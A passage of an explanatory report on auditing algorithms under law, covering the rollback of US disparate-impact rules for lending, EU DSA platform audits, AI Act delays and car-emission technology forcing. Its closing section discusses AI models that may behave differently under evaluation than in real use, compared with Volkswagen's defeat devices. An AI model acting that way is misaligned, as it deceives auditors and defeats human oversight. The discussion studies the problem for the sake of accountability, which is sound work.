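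The car-loan companies kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They had identified the inputs that best predicted applicants' protected characteristics, but lacked evidence of a clear business reason for using them. The examiners told them to review inputs before putting them into a model, and to check whether any served as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race.

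Outsiders cannot check how good the alternatives were, because the bureau keeps the names of examined companies confidential and gave no figures for "meaningfully" or for "comparable" predictive performance. It also did not report that any lender had adopted an alternative.

### Upstart and the price of a smaller gap

A lender and its auditor can disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, even when they have full figures. Upstart, an online lender, uses information about education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, argued that this disadvantaged graduates of a historically black university. Although no regulator had ordered it to, Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending for discrimination.

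Relman Colfax, which had unusually good access as a monitor, found a gap in approvals for black applicants and identified an alternative model that narrowed it with somewhat lower measured accuracy. The firm could not make Upstart adopt the alternative, and when the monitorship ended in 2024, the two still disagreed about whether it was accurate enough. Upstart had a commercial interest in keeping its more accurate model, but there was also room for genuine disagreement because Regulation B had never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up.

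### The withdrawal of disparate impact

President Trump's executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible. On 13 November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments in 32 days and adopted the proposal unchanged. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Most of the comments opposed removing the doctrine, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and the regulator had taken this position for the first time in nearly 50 years.

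The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some other anti-discrimination laws, whose wording the bureau considers more clearly about effects, but the Court has never decided whether the Act allows them. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied instead on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

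Opponents responded with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a lawsuit against the rule. They point out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case on which the doctrine rests. This argument is fairly weak because the phrase comes from the Court's opinion, not the employment statute. It helps them more that Congress considered but did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the credit law to intentional discrimination, although a bill can fail for many reasons.

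The bureau also worried that lenders would balance applicants by race to avoid liability, which might be unconstitutional. The plaintiffs answer that the bureau gave no example of this from five decades of practice. They add that credit is not zero-sum, so removing an unjustified barrier helps some borrowers without harming others. That is true when a lender can approve additional creditworthy people, but not always when it changes models. In the example above, Model 2 approves 60 more creditworthy people from group B but rejects 60 more from group A. Both sets of rejections are equally accurate, so the lender still has to justify whichever model it chooses.

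Under the new rule, the regulation largely stops covering unintentional discrimination. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement*, neutral criteria are now unlawful only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disadvantaging people by a protected characteristic. A model that learns to predict defaults may pick up a proxy for race that nobody intended or noticed. Examiners had told the car-loan companies to look for such proxies, but under the new wording an unintended proxy is no longer a violation.

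The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers spoken or written words and images, but not a lender's decisions about where to advertise or open branches. The bureau conceded that lenders might leave some groups out of advertising campaigns. An audit of advert delivery, like those in the Meta case, could still measure such an exclusion, but the finding would have much less legal force under the amended regulation.

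Lenders must still give reasons for denying credit. The government has withdrawn legal support for tools used to search for fairer models but kept it for tools used to explain decisions, which in principle allows a useful comparison between the two.

### Whether lenders stopped using the tools

Two of the four plaintiffs in the lawsuit, filed on 27 May 2026, sell these services. BLDS is a consultancy that analyses lending for discrimination, and SolasAI licenses software that measures gaps in credit models and suggests alternatives. Both allege that clients have cut spending. SolasAI adds that other companies paused contract negotiations in anticipation of the rule, and that it had to delay raising capital for its disparate-impact product. It had also expected strong growth from testing marketing models, but the narrower rule on discouragement makes that growth less likely.

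These claims fit the theory that audit tools depend on law, but the plaintiffs have a reason to emphasise their losses, because they must show that the rule has harmed them to bring the case. Mayer Brown (2026) calls this the most common obstacle for organisations, which must show that a rule directly interfered with their core business. The complaint contains no sales figures or number of lost clients. The plaintiffs also filed it almost two months before the rule took effect, so it cannot show what lenders did afterwards.

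National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* describes the change as the end of a legal requirement to test AI for accidental bias, but that requirement was indirect. A lender that failed to look for alternatives risked a lawsuit or a critical examination, though Regulation B did not order lenders to commission an audit. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the first plaintiff, runs FairLens, a platform on which companies can test different ways of reducing gaps in their models. NFHA argues that many FairLens users now have less incentive to check their models.

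The rule may even make voluntary testing risky. Two business groups, the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, had voiced fears that the bureau would treat efforts to reduce disparate impact as unlawful discrimination. Earlier sections assumed that a tool keeps some of its value when there is no law behind it. A change in the law can reduce that value too if lenders believe that using the tool could bring a legal penalty.

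Some lenders did not want the change. The Innovation Council, a group of financial technology companies that includes Upstart, told the bureau that disparate-impact liability provided a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". Its members may keep testing their models, although a comment to a regulator is weak evidence of what a company does.

Lenders still have other legal reasons to test. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. State laws also apply. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations over allegations that included failing to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact. The settlement came after the executive order but before the bureau changed its rule, so it shows that a state was willing to act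 on its own but not how states have responded since. A national lender may find it easier to keep one testing programme than to maintain a separate model for each state.

Federal enforcement was weakening in other ways at the same time, which makes the rule's effect hard to isolate. A lender may have stopped testing because of the rule, or because it no longer expected an examiner to ask about testing. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the rule as one of several administration actions to curb fair lending supervision. The NFHA told reporters that the government had halved the staff of the housing department's fair housing office (WTOP News, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, 2026).

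The courts could still restore the doctrine. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The bureau has asked the judge to uphold the rule, arguing that the challenge is largely a policy disagreement (Perera, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*, 2026). Two more organisations filed a separate suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the monitoring of Upstart, is one of the groups representing them. Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor, represents the plaintiffs in the earlier case.

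Demand for commercial bias-testing tools has therefore probably fallen, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how far. Some lenders may have stopped testing, while others may have moved the work in-house or switched to free software. Comparing sales of search tools and explanation tools before and after July 2026 would give a better answer, because the rule weakened the legal case for buying search tools but not explanation tools. SolasAI's software both explains and reduces gaps, so even the company's own accounts might not separate sales for each purpose.

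## European audit duties that came before the technical standards

Two European Union laws set duties before anyone had agreed how to check compliance. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and auditors have had to work out for themselves what to measure. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems raise the same problem, but lawmakers postponed them in 2026, before they took effect.

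### What the audit rules give the auditor

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must also give users some control over recommendations and respect limits on targeted advertising. Article 37 requires an independent audit of their compliance with these duties at least once a year.

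The company chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, work for it for more than 10 years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for DSA audits. It entitles auditors to all the data they need, including personal data, and to access to the company's computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. New York's bias auditors have no such right. If access were the main obstacle to a good audit, DSA audits should be far more thorough than New York's.

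For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence.

Auditors must always test a company's internal controls, which are its own checks on whether it complies. They must test its algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance with a duty or consider a test necessary. The regulation's preamble recommends testing algorithmic systems in general, using methods such as simulated environments, automatic collection of data from the live service, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. But a preamble to a European law only helps to interpret it and creates no duties.

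### Companies that supply their own yardstick

Under the regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself. If the company meets its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks on that benchmark, the auditor should still give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For its audit criteria, EY copied the text of the DSA and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours and "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, for which it would block a user's account in the region for 24 hours.

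An auditor can confirm that Meta answers complaints within 72 hours, but this does not settle whether 72 hours is fast enough. Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the DSA themselves, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. His example is Article 38, which requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this setting did not last on Facebook and Instagram, so users had to keep choosing it, but EY did not mention the problem.

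Auditors who interpret the law will sometimes disagree, and companies may then seek out the most convenient interpretation. Holznagel welcomes the disagreement because he thinks interpretations from several parties with different perspectives can help produce a consensus. Leaving the definitions to companies has not produced consistency either. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on the disclosure of influencer advertising. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

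### What auditors tested and what they took on trust

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, conducted 17 of the 19 first-round audits, which were published in late 2024. The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, a London company that also audits hiring software in New York, audited Wikipedia. According to Zornetta, most of the auditors relied heavily on the companies' existing processes and internal documents, with little evidence of independent testing.

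*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the first-round reports in detail and compared how auditors checked the same duties on different platforms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the control existed and was easy to reach | Lacked evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
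| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported checking how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no error rate | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, so left age detection unexamined |
| Do not target adverts using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that assign responsibility for the data | Tested that software blocks forbidden keywords |

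These checks can miss a great deal. An advertiser who cannot select an ethnic group may still reach it through location, as the researchers who tested Meta's adverts deliberately did. Neither a keyword filter nor a list of permitted targeting options detects this. A change in recommendations after a user adjusts a setting is better evidence, but the report on YouTube did not include the size of the change.

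KPMG acknowledged where it could not obtain enough evidence and gave TikTok negative conclusions there, while EY passed YouTube on checks for which it published no figures. Solarova and colleagues suspect that auditors treat their own uncertainty inconsistently. But they saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more detail about the tests.

Company documents can also be wrong in ways that an auditor would notice only by testing. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this error.

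In a broader disclaimer, EY's report on YouTube said that EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not work consistently and may contain biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and points out that the possibility of bias is a reason to test an algorithm. EY did inspect some of YouTube's code and documentation, but given the disclaimer, a reader cannot treat a positive conclusion as evidence that the recommendation algorithm is safe.

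Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the platform responds. For example, an auditor could create two groups of accounts with the same stated age of 15, and have one group watch football videos and the other cookery videos. If the two groups consistently see different adverts, the platform is probably profiling minors. An auditor could do this with black-box access, and the rules already allow it.

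Adverts in such tests also vary by chance, and the session length or the way a researcher sets up the accounts can alter the findings. Researchers have not agreed on how large a difference amounts to profiling. Auditors therefore still lack some of the technical means, but they could have run a basic version of this test in 2024.

### Where auditors declined to give an opinion

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions of the DSA in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six in its audit of TikTok. These provisions included the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. In each case the Commission was already investigating the company, and the auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen.

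Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. He suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The delegated regulation does let an auditor withhold a conclusion, as long as the report explains why reasonable assurance was impossible.

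However, Holznagel finds no exemption for duties under investigation. He argues that opening an investigation should count as grounds for reasonable doubt, which would oblige the auditor to do more testing. This seems the better reading, because the rules list external signs of risk among the grounds for doubt. EY also reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not prevented it from examining those duties.

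FTI did audit the duties that the Commission was investigating at X, and reached negative conclusions on two of the risk provisions. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it. However, FTI accepted that X gave outside researchers the required access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

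X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round it hired BDO, which withheld its opinion on the matters the Commission was investigating. X was free to change auditors, and its motive is unknown. But of the 19 companies with services in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X's change removed the only negative conclusions on systemic risk from the following year's record.

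### Three rounds of results

Nearly every platform fails its audit overall, although auditors find that it meets most of its duties. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 19 negative opinions in the second round of audits, published in late 2025. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. KPMG (2026), which sells these audits, calculated that negative results for individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

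Both sets of figures can be true because one failure is enough for a negative opinion. If a platform had 60 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would pass all of them only about 2% of the time (0.94^60 = 0.024). The overall opinion is therefore a very poor measure of how well a platform complies. The fall in negative conclusions is also hard to interpret, because companies may have improved or auditors may have withheld more opinions.

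The audits produced more useful findings where the criterion was clear. The DSA requires platforms to publish figures on content moderation, and auditors can compare those figures with internal records. In the first round, auditors found material inaccuracies at almost every platform, according to Zornetta. But few also compared the published figures with the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, a check that could have exposed further errors.

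An official benchmark can also make an audit more concrete. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies in the third round compared their procedures with those guidelines, which they had not done the year before. Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push users towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and judged the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub did not change its policy in response, so any correction depends on the Commission.

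### The AI Act's duties on bias and interpretation

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK* that the DSA and the AI Act both create demand for auditable evidence. The DSA calls for it once a service is running, whereas the AI Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. High-risk systems include software for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness.

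Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Unlike the New York rules, the article contains no formula for measuring bias, and the choice of formula can decide the result. Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job, and 100 of those in group A and 50 of those in group B are qualified. Hiring software selects 90 of the qualified applicants from group A, 45 from group B, and nobody else. It selects 90% of the qualified applicants in both groups, which looks fair, but it selects 45% of all applicants from group A and 22.5% from group B, so the impact ratio for group B is 0.5.

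A provider also needs to know who belongs to which group. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so a provider can test for gaps by sex or age more easily. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

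This permission removes a legal barrier, but a company still has to collect or estimate the data. The privacy safeguards may also make an outside audit harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could stop a provider from showing the sensitive data to an auditor, and once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the original test.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions on the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's output.

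A bank could meet this duty with a simple scorecard or with a complex model and a post-hoc explanation. Article 13 concerns what the bank's staff can understand. Unlike the US rule on credit denials, it does not require the bank to give applicants reasons, so they have to rely on a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. Article 13 also does not define "sufficiently" transparent. One could measure transparency by giving loan officers cases in which the system is sometimes wrong and counting how many errors they catch with and without the explanation. Checking only that the software displays an explanation does not show a provider whether anyone can use it.

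### What a harmonised standard would settle

The AI Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and committees of experts, many of them from industry, agree on the text. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers, though they can still show that a particular system breaks the law. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way.

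For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, providers check their own system and its documentation and sign a declaration of conformity, without an outside auditor. Lawmakers chose this partly because few independent bodies had the expertise to assess so many kinds of AI system. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. AI in products such as medical devices generally follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside assessor.

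Technical standards matter most where providers assess their own products. Without a standard, a provider of hiring software could choose the measure of bias that makes its product look best and then certify the result. A standard that specified the calculation would at least let a regulator repeat it. But a weak standard could do harm, because poor software that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

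### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. The Commission said a delay was needed because harmonised standards, guidance and other compliance tools were not ready, and because member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies that the AI Act needs. Without a delay, companies would have faced higher costs and legal uncertainty.

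The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had first proposed making the start of these duties explicitly depend on its own decision that the technical standards and other support were available, with these two dates as the latest possible.

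Critics objected that the delay rewarded slow standard-setting and industry pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Companies also send experts to the committees that write the standards, so those that wanted more time could benefit from slow progress. This does not prove that anyone stalled deliberately. The committees had to agree on difficult technical questions, and companies that had already prepared for the law would have preferred them to finish.

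The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which Article 41 of the AI Act allows when the standards bodies fail to deliver. These give the same presumption of compliance as the standards. Writing them would have taken time and expertise, and they might have been no better than the missing standards. But parts of the law could have started without standards or specifications, because a provider can document its training data and report error rates for different groups before a committee agrees on the best measure of bias. Lawmakers have sometimes used a deadline to force the development of new technology, as the United States did with car emissions in 1970.

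In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The first draft standard reached public consultation that month. It covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its compliance work. Separate standards are meant to cover bias and data quality. If the standards bodies meet their deadline, providers of hiring and credit software will have about 11 months to apply the standards before the first duties begin.

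### The Commission's own power to examine models

The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may order an evaluation to check compliance when the provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

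The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Google lobbied against source-code access while the law was in draft. The article does not mention a model's weights, but "other technical means" is broad enough that the Commission could ask to inspect them. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

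The Commission therefore has the power to demand deep access without being hired by the company, which most auditors in this field lack. It does not have an agreed set of tests to run, and the AI Act does not specify one. It can use behavioural tests, a provider's own results and whatever interpretability methods its experts trust, but a provider facing a large fine will probably challenge any method that other researchers dispute. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to demand access yet.

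Language models are also coming under the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, and the audit rules give its auditor about a year from then to finish the first report. For services built on large language models, the Commission's preamble to the audit rules advises auditors to look at the company's internal controls before deciding what to test. If the controls are weak or inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests of the system itself.

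## Car emission law: requiring technology that did not yet exist

European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. In 1970 the US Congress did the opposite with car pollution and set limits that carmakers said they could not meet. No new American car had a catalytic converter in 1974, but more than 80% had one a year later. This is the best historical evidence that a law can come before the technology needed to comply with it. But regulators in 1970 could already measure exhaust emissions, whereas AI auditors often lack a way to measure the property specified in the law.

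### Limits set ahead of the technology

Regulators had earlier waited for a working device before requiring one. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require pollution controls on cars, but the county's lawyers said such a rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Federal law from 1965 likewise allowed only limits that existing technology could meet. Under such rules, carmakers had little to gain from better controls. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, according to the federal appeals court decision in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973).

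The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide by at least 90% from 1970 levels in their 1975 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90% from 1971 levels in the 1976 models. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, accepted that industries would have to do what seemed impossible. Ford told Congress that, with the technology it knew, it could not keep making cars after 1 January 1975, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

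The catalytic converter had already been invented. It passes exhaust gas over small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which help turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. However, nobody had tested it in extreme heat or cold, and it did not work with leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore had to regulate fuel as well as cars, and in 1974 it introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in new cars with converters.

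### A one-year delay, with conditions

The law let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if carmakers had tried in good faith and could show that effective technology was unavailable. Five companies applied in spring 1972. Of the 500 test cars the EPA had data on, only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to comply. EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus still refused the delay, predicting that carmakers could improve their converters in time.

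The appeals court sent the case back to him in February 1973. It agreed that he could rely on technology still in development, but wanted firmer support for his prediction. It also thought that wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one. In April he suspended the limits for a year and set weaker ones in their place. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a hearing record that reprints his order, gives the figures in grams per mile:

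| Cars covered | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Federal interim limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limits in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original federal limits, 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Ruckelshaus feared that putting converters on every model at once would cause parts shortages and assembly faults severe enough to disrupt the economy. He therefore set limits strict enough to require converters only in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Every manufacturer selling there would gain experience before the national limits took effect. White reported in *The auto pollution muddle* (1973) that all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

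Ruckelshaus expected most models outside California to meet the interim limits without converters, but carmakers fitted converters far more widely than he had predicted. They may have done so for commercial reasons, because their earlier method of cutting emissions, adjusting the engine's fuel mixture and spark timing, had made cars less economical and less pleasant to drive.

Congress delayed the original limits on hydrocarbons until 1980 and on carbon monoxide until 1981, and relaxed the future limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Ford was wrong that production would have to stop, but it never had to meet the original limits in 1975, so nobody knows whether it could have.

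### When technology forcing works

Economists and lawyers call this approach technology forcing. The National Research Council defines it as setting an emission limit and a deadline for meeting it when the necessary technology has worked in experiments but is not ready for wide commercial use. This is less ambitious than requiring a completely new invention. The 1970 law let carmakers choose their own technology, so they could look for the cheapest way to comply.

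Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, examined patents from 1970 to 1998 and found that carmakers and their suppliers developed more advanced emission controls in response to rules requiring technology that did not yet exist. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found a similar effect for equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke. Regulation stimulated more invention than public research spending did, and companies also responded to regulation they only expected. A deadline can therefore have an effect before it arrives, though probably a smaller one if companies expect the government to postpone it.

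Carmakers faced a similar demand over airbags at the same time. In 1970 the federal government required cars to protect front-seat occupants by July 1973 without relying on them to fasten a belt. Carmakers fought this rule as fiercely as the emission limits, and regulators repeatedly changed course and missed their goals. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, discuss the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave's explanation that the EPA's deadlines were more credible. The EPA needed an act of Congress to delay its limits beyond the one-year suspension, while the road safety agency could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects the technology, which required carmakers and suppliers to develop complex systems together. Both explanations may be partly right.

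California weakened its early electric-car quota even though it began with a small share of sales. In 1990 the state required 2% of large manufacturers' new cars to produce no exhaust emissions by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The rule didn't specify a technology, but only battery-powered cars could realistically comply at the time. Batteries were still expensive and had a short range, and in 1996 the state dropped the quotas for the years before 2003. It later let manufacturers meet part of the remaining quota with other low-emission cars.

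A regulator therefore needs to judge how close a technology is to working on a large scale. The EPA could not rely on the industry alone for this. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left a gap in the available information. The EPA responded with its own technical assessments and public hearings between 1972 and 1975.

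### Forcing a remedy and forcing a measurement

The EPA published its test procedure in June 1971, on the same day as the limits. In this kind of test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. The procedure was new enough that much of the carmakers' data in 1972 came from other tests, and the EPA had to convert it with imprecise calculations. But an engineer could still test whether a new converter brought a car below 0.41 grams per mile.

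When a law requires a better result on a test that already exists, companies have to develop a remedy. If it instead requires evidence about a property that nobody can yet test reliably, they have to develop a way to measure that property. This is harder because a company cannot easily tell whether it has succeeded, and the regulator cannot easily tell whether to believe the company's evidence.

Regulation has sometimes led to better measurements. Fuel evaporates from parked cars, and the early test collected the vapour in canisters attached to particular vents, so it missed leaks elsewhere. General Motors, one of the regulated companies, developed a more complete test that puts the whole car in a sealed housing and measures the change in hydrocarbons in the air. California adopted it for 1975 models, according to *California Retrofit Emission Control Program* (2021).

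The airbag rule depended on a test that was not ready. It required cars to protect a test dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the government could force carmakers to develop new safety technology, but blocked the rule because the dummy's specification was too loose to give objective results. The road safety agency adopted a more detailed specification in 1973. The legal duty helped to produce a better dummy, but only after the court refused to enforce the rule without one.

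In both cases, engineers already knew what they wanted to measure, either the mass of fuel vapour or the forces a crash exerts on a body. They could check a new instrument against known quantities before using it to judge a car.

### Clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road

An established test can also stop measuring what the law is meant to control. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to study three diesel cars. They measured each car's exhaust with portable instruments carried in the car on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and hills, and published the study in 2014. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was then 0.07 grams per mile.

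| Car | Emissions on the road compared with the limit | Grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | 1.05 to 2.45 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | 0.35 to 1.40 |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit | Generally 0.07 or less |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a California government laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the instruments or the routes caused the Volkswagens' high results, and showed that a diesel car could be fairly clean on the road. Even the Jetta's lowest result was above the limit of 1.0 for cars built in 1981, although the test conditions were different.

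The researchers could publish these figures but could not make Volkswagen explain them. The EPA and California's regulator investigated and threatened to withhold approval of the company's 2016 models. Volkswagen's deception became public in September 2015. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the company had fitted 11 million vehicles with "defeat devices", which reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving.

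Besides prototypes, the EPA and California already tested cars that customers had been driving, and they required manufacturers to test such cars too. These tests could reveal a worn-out converter, but most were also done in laboratories, so repeating them more often would have done little to expose cars that behaved differently on the road.

From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. On the road, they could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because driving conditions vary and portable instruments are less precise. The EU later tightened this allowance. Researchers had already used portable instruments to find the problem, so the EU did not have to force anyone to invent them.

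### Whether an AI law could do the same

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the lessons of emissions enforcement to AI. It proposes mandatory comparisons between a system's behaviour under evaluation and in actual use, strict liability for engineered defeat devices, and a right for third parties to take legal action. The comparisons would address the concern that some models behave differently under test. A car's emissions are measured in grams per mile both on the road and in the laboratory, but a chatbot's users ask different questions from its evaluators, so an auditor would have to decide which differences in its answers matter. Volkswagen built its devices deliberately, whereas an AI system might acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, which leaves open who should be liable.

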